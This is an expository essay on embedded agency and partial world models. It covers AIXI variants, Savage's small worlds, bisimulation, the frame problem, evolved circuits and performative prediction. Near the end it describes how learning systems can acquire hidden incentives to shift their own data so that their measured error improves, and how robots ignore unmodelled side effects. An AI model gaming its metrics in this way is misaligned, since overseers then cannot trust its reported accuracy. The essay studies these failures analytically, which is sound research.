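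If that amount were 10 percentage points, joint AIXI's probability for the whole run of rewards would be below 1 per cent after 44 such turns, and would keep falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem. If its program that copies the action starts with a weight of one in a thousand, AIXI's probability for the correct rewards can never fall below that. In joint AIXI, every hypothesis also has to predict the actions. If the actions follow no computable pattern, even a hypothesis that predicts every reward correctly keeps losing weight because it mispredicts actions.

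Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, with the rest going to the possibility that the sequence stops. A small correction called normalisation helps. It divides the probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Together the two results show that in the copying environment the original agent keeps expecting the interaction to end. If it kept expecting the wrong reward instead, normalising wouldn't correct its predictions.

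Wyeth and Hutter think normalisation is unlikely to work for environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also describe a mixture that weights each hypothesis only by how well it predicted percepts from actions. This mixture does at least as well as ordinary AIXI's, up to a constant factor.

The failure may never happen in practice. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assumed that an adversary chooses them. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce one of the harmful sequences. Their theorem shows that predicting actions and percepts together can spoil a prediction that ordinary AIXI gets right, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly.

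### Agents that predict themselves

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone much further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which considers agents embedded to various degrees in the computation that makes up the universe. In the most extreme case, the agent is just a group of bits on the universe's memory tape, which the universe can rewrite like any others, so an anvil falling on the agent presents no special difficulty. Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Soares objects that it requires a probability distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment, which is much of what naturalized induction was supposed to supply. Demski and Garrabrant object that it defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a very intelligent designer outside the universe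 who selects the agent.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, a 2023 paper by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, which is closer to the original. AIXI searches through all its possible future actions, while Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from experience of its own behaviour and picks the current action that looks best given that prediction. This adds uncertainty about its own policy, but it keeps separate beliefs about itself and the environment, and treats its actions as evidence only about itself. Wyeth thinks this makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency, and says that Catt and colleagues meant it as a model of policy distillation, the training of a fast policy to imitate slow planning. They also had to assume that the agent's true policy was among those it considered, and they gave no example of this, though reflective oracles can supply one.

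An agent that predicts its own actions may also doubt that it will follow its plan. In an example Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, arriving is worth 10 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it is only 40 per cent likely to swim, jumping in is worth 4, so it stays on shore and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI would jump in and swim because it assumes it will carry out its plan. The cleaning robot goes back into the radioactive room because it makes the same assumption. Wyeth concludes that some trade-off here is probably unavoidable.

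Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally relied on an assumption that, according to Wyeth, implicitly excludes such cases. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) claim to prove without this assumption that Self-AIXI acts near-optimally in the long run. They prove a similar result for their own agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment and directly predicts the reward that will follow each action. AIQI still needs a grain of truth about itself, because those rewards depend on its later actions.

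This kind of guarantee gives little protection against anvils, because it compares an agent with the best that any agent could do from the same point on. Once the anvil has fallen, no agent could earn any more reward, so the crushed agent counts as optimal. AIQI also acts at random on a fixed share of its turns, so if one of its actions drops an anvil, it will eventually take that action.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give an agent hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, its way of learning and everyone else. The agent predicts its own actions and its percepts together, so it can use what it learns about itself to predict others. This matters most among similar agents. Suppose two copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better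 if both cooperate. An agent will defect if it treats its choice as independent of its copy's. Meulemans and colleagues' agent can take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. They prove that a preference for short programs favours universes with similar agents, because two similar agents take fewer bits to describe than two different ones.

The predictions of Meulemans and colleagues' agent become accurate if the true universe is among its hypotheses. They use an extension of reflective oracles to ensure that it is. The agent therefore has a much richer self-model than AIXI, but it is still an ideal agent.

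Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* combines joint AIXI with a reflective oracle and calls the result *self-reflective AIXI*. With the oracle, the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses, so it learns to predict both its actions and their results. Whether it starts with joint or separate beliefs about itself and the world hardly matters, because with the oracle the two differ by at most a constant factor. Every finite history has a positive probability, which prevents the 0/0 error, but Wyeth leaves open what happens when an action's probability gets very close to zero.

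Since self-reflective AIXI plans only one step ahead and forecasts the rest, it can learn that radiation will override its choices in certain rooms. Wyeth argues that it will then value its actions correctly in the long run, if the oracle machines can compute the environment, the policy and the interference, and if the interference always leaves every action some minimum chance of occurring. He also offered a theorem that an agent will do nearly as well as an optimal planner, at least in a deterministic environment, if it is confident enough that it will go on choosing in the same way. But a later note marks the theorem as "currently broken", because the agent may underestimate actions that it doesn't normally take. Swimming is such an action for the agent on the shore. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

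Self-reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which no agent inside a finite computer could have. AIXI and its unlimited variants would have no reason to want more computing power, or to use a calculator or a notepad. Wyeth acknowledges the risk of a "theory of nothing", and no longer expects work on AIXI to explain directly how an agent should use limited resources. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes self-modelling agents that can evaluate an increase in their own computing power.

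## What a model can leave out without harm

An agent that has to omit most of the world from its model needs a way to tell which omissions are harmless. The statistician Leonard Savage approached this question through human decisions in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He represented a decision as a table in which each row is an act, each column is a possible state of the world, and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. If a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, they choose as if they had assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

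Taken literally, the table would need a column for every possible course of events, because almost anything might affect how an act turns out. Savage called this full set of possibilities the *grand world*. People decide in a *small world*, where each of a few states stands for many states of the grand world. Each consequence in a small world also combines many possibilities. An entry of "£1,000", for example, is really a gamble on prices, health and everything else that determines what the money will do for the person.

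### When a small world agrees with the large one

Suppose a farmer divides next summer into two states, wet and dry, and gives each a probability of 1/2. One possible consequence is a barn full of hay. Its value depends on the market, which the farmer's small world omits. Rain spoils other farmers' hay, so a full barn is worth £2,000 after a wet summer and £1,000 after a dry one. The farmer values a full barn at the average, £1,500.

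A neighbour now offers a barn full of hay if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. In the small world the offer is worth half of £1,500, or £750. Its real value is half of £2,000, or £1,000. The farmer would turn it down at a price of £900, and so give up an average gain of £100.

The price of hay could vary far more than this without harm if it had nothing to do with the weather. Let B be a state of the small world, c(B) the consequence that a plan gives in that state, and U its utility in full detail. The small world values the plan at

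Σ P(B) · E[U(c(B))]

while the grand world values it at

Σ P(B) · E[U(c(B)) | B].

The two agree if every consequence has the same expected utility in every B. The farmer could also fix the table by listing "hay in a wet year" and "hay in a dry year" as separate consequences, but would need to know about the market to do that.

A small world can fail this test and still produce consistent choices. If every prize were hay, and hay were worth twice as much after a wet summer as after a dry one, someone who knew this would bet as if a wet summer had a probability of 2/3, even if they thought it was 1/2. Savage called a small world in which preferences obey his axioms a pseudo-microcosm, and kept the word "microcosm" for one whose probabilities also match those of the grand world. He thought people were unlikely to mistake one for the other, but he had no practical test to tell them apart and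 considered that a reason for caution.

A lottery is a safe case. Savage observed that the numbers drawn do not affect what most things are worth to a person, unless that person, or someone they have dealings with, holds a ticket. The numbers are then statistically independent of whatever determines the value of the prizes, which is enough to make the small world agree with the larger one. He wanted a simple way to recognise such independence but did not have one. His exception about tickets shows why it is hard to find. A friend's ticket is the kind of fact that a small world omits, and anyone who could check for every such connection would already have a model of the larger world.

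In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians use it everywhere. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted: in a small world one can always look before one leaps, while in a large world there are some bridges one can't cross before coming to them. According to *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds?*, an aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system is in a large world because the operating conditions are so complex and uncertain.

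An agent may not know that its world is large. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) calls a world large if the learner has not anticipated everything relevant about the situation. The farmer is in a large world by that standard but doesn't know it. Two kinds of summer are easy to foresee, so the farmer might well feel able to plan for everything relevant before acting.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, questioned whether the theory had special authority even in small worlds. He argued that people construct their small worlds, and that an expected-utility calculation is an argument by analogy, which compares their problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy suits some problems, but for others a different argument is better. It suits the farmer's problem poorly, because a casino chip is worth the same whichever number wins, while the value of hay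 depends on what happens. An engineer who decides which variables a machine will have makes this kind of argument on the machine's behalf.

### Grouping states that behave alike

Savage's table describes a single choice. An agent in a Markov decision process makes many, and each of them changes the situation for the next, so a safe grouping also has to preserve where actions lead. Computer scientists call such a grouping a *bisimulation*. Two states s and t may share a group if, for every action a, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group C:

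R(s,a) = R(t,a)

Σ P(s' | s,a) = Σ P(s' | t,a), with both sums over all s' in C

The agent can then treat each group as a single state, and the best policy for the grouped process is also best for the full one.

If x stands for the modelled variables and u for the omitted ones, each value of x defines a group of states. Leaving out u does no harm if, within each group, neither the reward nor the probability of the next x depends on u. How common each value of u is then doesn't matter, so the model stays correct when the agent moves to a place with a different mix. The drug machine failed this condition because its model omitted the patients' kidneys.

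Bisimulation restricts how u may affect x. It places no restriction on how the agent's actions affect u.

### The robot and the rug

Suppose a robot with muddy wheels has to deliver a parcel in somebody's house and loses 1 point for each step it takes. The route across the rug takes 4 steps, and the route around it takes 7. The robot's model includes its position and whether it has the parcel, but not the rug.

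Each state in the model stands for two states of the house, one with a clean rug and one with a dirty rug. This grouping is a bisimulation because the rug's condition changes neither the cost of a step nor where the step leads. The model correctly predicts a cost of 4 for the route across the rug and 7 for the other, so the robot takes the route across the rug, delivers the parcel and leaves mud on the rug.

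The farmer lost money because of the omission, and the drug machine's predictions failed on the ward, but the robot has no comparable failure. Everything it predicts comes true however often it crosses the rug, so more data or longer training would only confirm its model. A model can therefore be sufficient for performing a task without adequately covering the task's consequences.

Suppose that cleaning the rug would cost the owner 10 in the same units. Crossing a clean rug then costs 14 in total, while going around it still costs 7. Any cleaning bill above 3 makes the longer route better. If the robot's reward included the bill, the old grouping would no longer be a bisimulation, because a muddy crossing would cost 10 more on a clean rug than on a dirty one. The robot would need another variable to record whether the rug is clean, since it should go around a clean rug but may as well cross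 a dirty one.

Whether an omission is harmless depends on the reward as well as the world. The designer of a household robot can't list everything that owners would mind losing, so some researchers propose general penalties for side effects.

### Models built for value

A bisimulation must get every reward and every move between groups right, including those the agent would never choose. *Value equivalence* is a weaker requirement. Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, call a model value-equivalent if every policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The model can be wrong about everything else. If the robot's model put the route around the rug at 20 steps instead of 7, the robot would still cross the rug, so the error would do no harm.

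A value-equivalent model is safe only for the rewards it was built for. With the cleaning bill added, the robot would compare 14 for crossing with 20 for going around, and would cross again, although the true figure for going around is 7. A robot with the correct distances would go around.

Veeriah, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *GrASP*, describe how to train a model of this kind, with a design that they share with the planning program MuZero. One neural network turns an observation into a list of numbers, which they call an abstract state. Another predicts the next abstract state after an action, and two more predict reward and value. Training adjusts the networks to reduce

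Σ [(reward − predicted reward)² + (value − predicted value)²].

The value in this sum is an estimate based on the rewards that followed. Neither term compares an abstract state with the actual surroundings, or a predicted observation with a real one. A rug that never affects the reward adds nothing to the error, so training does not push the networks to represent it.

Alver and Precup apply value equivalence to models that omit some features of the environment. In their Squirrel's World, a squirrel must cross a 5-by-16 grid to reach a nut. A hawk flies back and forth at five times the squirrel's speed, and bushes in some cells give shelter. To plan well, the squirrel needs to know its own position and the hawk's, as well as the hawk's direction. Its model can leave out the cloud, the wind and the weather. Alver and Precup prove that planning with such a model loses no value, though this is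 nearly true by definition.

Leaving features out of a model also reduces the computation needed for planning. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly updates the value of every state, and the work per round grows with the square of the number of states. Dropping a single yes-or-no feature halves the number of states, which cuts the work per round to a quarter. A smaller model also tends to need less data.

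Leaving things out can even make an agent more reliable. In an experiment by Alver and Precup, an agent had to reach a goal in one room while coloured balls drifted around a second room, where they could not affect the agent. An agent trained in the ordinary way among blue balls failed completely when the balls were removed. Alver and Precup trained another agent among balls of four colours and let only its estimates of value shape its representation of what it saw. That agent did well with no balls, with balls of new colours, and with boxes.

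This training teaches an agent to ignore whatever varies without affecting its reward. Rugs vary from house to house, and their cleanliness doesn't affect the delivery robot's reward, so the better the method worked, the more thoroughly the robot would ignore them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) states the usual principle that a world-model need only capture the aspects of the environment that are useful for prediction and decision-making. Information about the rug is useless for the robot's decisions as long as its reward stays the same, but it would help the owner decide whether to let the robot in.

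### Models that cover only some actions

A model can also be partial by making no predictions about some actions. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) bases this kind of partial model on *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment allows a creature to do. For example, water affords swimming to a fish.

Their definition starts from an *intent*, the outcome that an action is supposed to have. For each state s, the intent of action a is a probability distribution I(s) over next states. An action satisfies its intent to degree ε if

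d(I(s), P(· | s,a)) ≤ ε.

Here d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. An affordance is a set of pairs of states and actions that satisfy their intents to the chosen degree. An agent in a grid can move left from anywhere except the cells beside the left-hand wall, so "move left" in those cells drops out. The agent models only the pairs in the set and plans as if the others were impossible. (Khetarpal and colleagues also bound the value that it can lose by doing this.)

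Khetarpal and colleagues tested the idea in a square room, 2 units wide, with a wall through the middle. An action pushed the agent by some amount in each direction, with a little random noise. The agent stayed where it was if the push would have taken it through a wall. They trained five ordinary models, which had to predict the result of every action, and five that left out actions unlikely to achieve any intent, as judged by a separate network trained at the same time. The two kinds reached similar training errors.

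The ordinary and partial models behaved differently near the wall. For a push of 0.2 away from it, a kind of action that appeared in training, two of the five ordinary models gave a wrong or displaced prediction, while all five partial models were nearly perfect. For a push of 0.75, larger than any in training, only one ordinary model predicted well, but all five partial models gave reasonable predictions. For a push of 0.75 into the wall, the ordinary models predicted that the agent could pass through it, while the partial models made no prediction because the separate network had ruled the action out.

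Five models of each kind is a small sample, and Khetarpal and colleagues judged many of the predictions by eye. But the explanation is convincing. The partial models only had to learn that the new position is the old one plus the push, while the ordinary models also had to learn how walls stop things.

How much a model should leave out also depends on how much data there is. In a 19-by-19 grid, with data from 25 to 200 short trips, the best plans came from models that covered an intermediate number of actions. Models that covered more were too inaccurate, and models that covered fewer ruled out useful moves. As the data increased, the best models covered more actions.

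However, an agent can still take an action that its model leaves out. A robot can drive into a wall, and its model then has no prediction about what happens to the wall. Actions inside the model can also do more than their intents describe. In the experiment, an intent was just movement in one of four directions, so a robot that moves left and muddies a rug has fully achieved its intent. The formal definition is stricter because an intent covers the whole next state. The muddied rug would then show up as a difference from the intended state, but only if someone had included the rug in the state. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest modelling the long-term side effects that match no intent, but leave this to future work.

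### Summaries that different agents share

If each agent's goals determine what it can safely ignore, a robot and its owner might summarize the house in ways that have little in common. In *Natural Latents* (2025), the abstraction researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a condition under which this can't happen. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about the same observations but may explain those observations with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that the other's latents contain the same information as its own.

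A *natural latent* has to meet two conditions. The parts of the observations must be independent of each other given the latent, and it must be possible to work out the latent even when any one part is missing. If there are only two parts, either one is enough to work out the latent.

Whether the robot has crossed the muddy rug is an example of a natural latent. Suppose that mud gets onto the rug only when the robot crosses both its left and right halves. Someone who knows that the robot has crossed can learn nothing more about the pattern of specks on the right from the exact pattern on the left. Anyone who looks at either half can also see whether the robot has crossed.

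Suppose another agent explains the same two halves with a different latent, M, and that the halves are independent given M. Each half shows whether the robot has crossed, so the two always agree on this. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so M must determine whether the robot has crossed, even if the other agent has no word for it.

This is a good reason to expect agents that study the same things to share some concepts. It doesn't apply to the delivery robot, because it assumes that both agents predict the same observations, and the robot makes no predictions about the rug. The argument also doesn't cover details that leave only one trace. A key hidden under one corner of the rug may matter a great deal to the owner, but the rest of the rug gives no sign of it.

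### What general competence guarantees

A robot with a single errand can ignore rugs, but we might expect a robot that can do almost anything to know about them. *General agents contain world models*, a 2025 paper that recovers a world-model from an agent's policy, makes this expectation precise.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. It is also *communicating*, which means that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal requires something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.

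The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any n greater than 1, its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a transition has a probability of one half and an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals of depth 101, the estimate of that probability is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. At depth 10,001 it is within 0.7 points. For an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible, the goals would need a depth of 901 to guarantee an estimate within 7 points. Even a poor agent must therefore know its environment accurately if it has some success with long enough goals.

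The proof uses bets. Suppose a door opens on 35 per cent of pushes. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways: turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The agent can't influence the door, so its first turn shows which result it considers more likely. An ideal agent turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, and 7 out of 20 matches the door's 35 per cent. Repeating this for every transition recovers the whole model.

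Savage's theory also derives probabilities from a person's choices, but these probabilities are the person's own beliefs and may be false. One can even fit beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts at random. *General agents contain world models* recovers the environment's real probabilities because it assumes the agent succeeds.

An experiment suggests that a world-model can be recovered from an agent even if the agent fails at some goals. The agents learned from random wandering in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

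The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1 per cent and an agent does 90 per cent as well as possible at depth 101, its model's estimate of that probability can be wrong by up to about 1.5 percentage points, so a model in which the event never happens is within the bound. For example, a robot could pass every test at this depth without knowing that it tears the rug on one crossing in a hundred.

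An agent's model can also leave out what causes what. If two lamps always go out in the same step, a robot can predict both, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing whether one controls the other. If someone rewired the house, the robot would need to know this. According to *General agents contain world models*, an agent therefore needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to cope with new goals.

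Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. His agents may choose at random and may see only part of the state. The failure rate δ now has to be below one half, because an agent that only has to do half as well as possible could toss a coin between the two bets and reveal nothing. For goals of depth 2n + 1 the error is at most

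√[2P(1 − P)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

With P at one half, δ at 0.1 and a depth of 201, this comes to about 8 percentage points, compared with about 5 from the original theorem. He also proves that a deterministic agent's policy on goals with only two alternatives is enough to recover the model, so the agent has to master far fewer goals.

Surprisingly, the result for partial observation holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states. A blind agent that must bet on how often a door will open needs to know the probability, even if it never finds out whether it won. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. After its first action, the blind agent can wander at random, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually reach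 the door. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

Competence therefore guarantees knowledge only of what the goals mention. Suppose the delivery robot is perfect at every goal, of any depth, that concerns its position and the parcel. Its policy then determines exactly how its actions affect its position and the parcel, but not how they affect the rug. To force it to learn about the rug, someone would have to think of the rug and set goals that include it, such as "deliver the parcel and keep the rug clean". The theorem would not cover even those goals if the mud never came out, because no sequence of actions would lead back to a clean rug and the environment would therefore not be communicating.

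## How actions reach past the model

The delivery robot dirtied the rug through ignorance of the effect, because its model contained no rug. Another robot might predict the mud correctly and cross anyway out of disregard, because its reward gives it no reason to go around. A better model would help the first robot but not the second, which already predicts the mud. Since the rug looks the same in both cases, the owner would need evidence of what the robot predicted to tell which problem it has.

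### Effects that nobody listed

AI researchers first met the problem of unlisted effects in logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. They found that such a proof needs rules for what each action leaves unchanged as well as for what it changes. For example, to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

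The robot's errand has the same difficulty. Let s be a situation, and let do(carry, s) be the situation after the robot has carried the parcel to the study. The robot starts with two statements:

Clean(rug, s)

At(parcel, study, do(carry, s))

Nothing follows about the rug after the delivery. As far as logic is concerned, anything that the rules don't mention might have changed. To conclude that the rug is still clean, the robot needs another rule, called a frame axiom:

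If Clean(rug, s), then Clean(rug, do(carry, s)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) defines the frame problem as the challenge of representing the effects of actions in logic without listing a large number of obvious non-effects. If a model has 100 facts and 50 actions, and each action changes two facts, its programmer has to write 100 rules for the changes and 4,900 frame axioms for what each action leaves unchanged.

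The usual solution replaces the thousands of axioms with one presumption, that a fact persists unless, under some rule, the action ends it. This requires a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, and simple versions produce strange results. But a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

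When the list of an action's effects is incomplete, the presumption that everything unlisted stays the same can produce false predictions. Suppose the model includes the rug but has no rule that muddy wheels dirty it. Without frame axioms or the presumption, the robot would draw no conclusion about the rug, but with the presumption it wrongly concludes that the rug will stay clean. It could at least discover this error by looking back at the rug.

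The programmer could add the missing knowledge as a general rule, so that nobody has to repeat it for every action that crosses the rug:

If Muddy(wheels, s) and On(robot, rug, s), then not Clean(rug, s).

Now the robot rolls onto the clean rug. By the presumption, the rug should stay clean and the wheels should stay muddy, but the new rule doesn't allow both. Either the rug gets dirty or the wheels come clean when they touch it. Each outcome changes one fact besides the robot's position, so a program that picks the outcome with the fewest changes can't choose between them. People can, because they know that mud goes from wheels to rugs, but the rule contains no information about which fact causes which. Working out such indirect effects is called the *ramification problem*.

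The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every exception to a rule about what an action does. For example, "Carrying the parcel puts it in the study" is false if the battery is flat, the study is locked or someone has nailed the parcel to the floor. In the notation for partial models, a qualification is something in u that stops an action from having its usual effect on x, while a ramification is an indirect change in either x or u.

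Philosophers see these problems as signs of a more general one. According to *Frame Problem*, an overview on a University of Michigan website, John Haugeland asks how anyone keeps track of important side effects without constantly checking for them. The formal solutions don't answer this, because they typically assume that the reasoner knows every possible cause of a given kind of effect.

A program of the kind that McCarthy and Hayes wanted may be unable to predict a consequence of its actions, and it disregards any consequence that isn't part of its goal, even one it can predict. Without a rule about mud, it can't derive that the rug will be dirty. Even if it can derive this, a plan that crosses the rug still provably achieves the goal when the goal is only that the parcel be in the study.

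### Physical channels that nobody drew

A logician can at least add a missing effect to the list. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, built a device whose important effects were missing from the kind of description engineers use (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells. A string of bits sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes its inputs from. Engineers normally run such a chip with a clock, which makes the circuit wait until every signal has settled at 0 or 1 before using it. They can then safely ignore the voltages in between and the exact speed of each cell when they design the circuit.

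Thompson removed the clock and looked for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells in a 10-by-10 square and no external parts. A cell responds in billionths of a second, but even the 10 kHz tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat, so the circuit had to measure times far longer than its cells' response times.

An evolutionary search designed the circuit. According to McDaniel's slides on *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, the search started with 50 strings of 1,800 bits. The computer scored every string by loading it into the physical chip, playing the tones and rating the response. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of strings picked by rank, and the fittest string could expect twice as many offspring as the median one. The search combined two parents with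 a probability of 0.7. It then flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0015, an average of 2.7 flips per string.

After thousands of generations, the circuit could distinguish the tones, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021). Thompson then tested which cells it needed by holding them at constant values. Most made no difference, but a few mattered even though they had no chain of connections to the output that would appear on a circuit diagram.

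Thompson suggested that the cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded the same bits into another part of the same chip, though its circuit diagram would be identical. Both findings suggest that the circuit depended on physical details of the particular cells it originally used.

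The search had no model of the circuit and just kept the strings that scored well, so the distinction between being ignorant of these effects and disregarding them hardly applies to it. The partial model was the engineer's diagram. If Thompson had scored the strings in a simulator based on that diagram, the disconnected cells would have done nothing, and the search couldn't have found this circuit.

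A similar experiment at Sussex produced a radio. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that connected transistors on a circuit board to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. One successful circuit picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them instead of generating its own. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), the experimenters found after exhaustive tests that a long track on the board was acting as the antenna. Bird thought one mutation had probably made the circuit sensitive to radio frequencies.

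The score depended on the output, so a wave picked up from nearby computers could score as well as one the circuit generated. The circuit would have had nothing to amplify in a room without computers. FoAM's *adaptive machines* gives three reasons why such a sensor could arise: the search built and tested its circuits in a real environment, the experimenters hadn't restricted each part to a set function, and the parts responded to many kinds of stimulus. It compares the radio to only one earlier device, Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear, and argues that it would be hard to produce anything similar in simulation.

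The computers in the laboratory are an even better example of action beyond a model. Ordinary programs have variables for files and pixels but none for radio waves, yet running them makes the computer emit radio waves. The laboratory computers had presumably done this for as long as they had been switched on, without consequences that anyone noticed. The emissions began to matter when something nearby could receive them. An effect that a program doesn't represent can therefore become important without any change in the program.

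### Effects that return as data

A model can also affect the world through its predictions. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are supposed to predict. The builders in Demski and Garrabrant's road example wanted to prove the mapmaker wrong, but a prediction can change the outcome even when nobody has that aim.

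Let θ be a model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) its loss on an example z, and D(θ) the distribution of examples that arises when people use the model. A common practice is to retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min(θ) E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Each round finds the parameters that best fit the current data, without accounting for the new data those parameters will produce. If the procedure settles, it settles on a *performatively stable* model, which is the best model for the data it produces.

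Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss has curvature of at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so for this distance to shrink, ε has to be less than 1, which means the data must move less than the model did.

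Suppose a forecaster publishes an expected price for hay each year. Farmers grow more hay when the forecast is high, which lowers the price. If the price is £150 minus half the forecast, a forecast of £120 leads to a price of £90. The forecaster then uses each year's price as the next year's forecast, so the next two prices are £105 and £97.50. The forecasts approach £100, and a forecast of £100 leads to a price of £100.

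If farmers respond three times as strongly, the price might be £250 minus one and a half times the forecast. A forecast of £100 would still come true, but the forecaster may never reach it. A forecast of £120 leads to a price of £70, then £145, then £32.50, and the error grows by half each year. Anyone who saw only the prices would think the hay market was volatile, although the forecasts are causing the swings.

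Smaller corrections would help in this case. If the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way towards the latest price each year, the forecasts run £120, £110, £105, £102.50. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a much more general result. It applies to any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among all the models that such an algorithm has used becomes approximately stable, no matter how the data respond.

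This is a weaker kind of stability, and reaching it can take many models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) treats keeping that number low as a goal in its own right. That seems sensible for a bank, which can find out how borrowers respond to a model only by using it on them.

Even a stable model need not be the best one. Suppose that 5 per cent of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk. A prediction of 10 per cent then comes true. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared error of that prediction is 0.09. A prediction of zero would be false, since 5 per cent would default, but its error would be only 0.05. The false prediction has the lower error because it causes fewer defaults, and rare events are easier to predict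 by this measure.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces. Finding one is generally harder than finding a stable model, because this loss can be shaped like a hill even when every condition for successful retraining holds. They also show that in some cases a stable model is nearly optimal.

Good predictions don't show how much the model has affected people. In the bank's records, the prediction of 10 per cent would look perfectly accurate, and nothing would show that it had caused half of the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the stronger result that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. This roughly means that no practical test could tell them apart.

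A learning system might also come to change its data because doing so improves its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) defines four terms for this. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

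The bank has an incentive to predict zero, because that lowers the measured error. Ordinary retraining hides this incentive, because each round treats last year's defaults as fixed and moves the prediction to 10 per cent. But if the bank tried several models on different branches and kept the one with the lowest error, this procedure would favour the model that predicts zero, even without any information about why borrowers default. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* demonstrates a similar change with meta-learning, where adding an outer learning process that adjusts an inner one can reveal an incentive that was hidden under the inner process alone.

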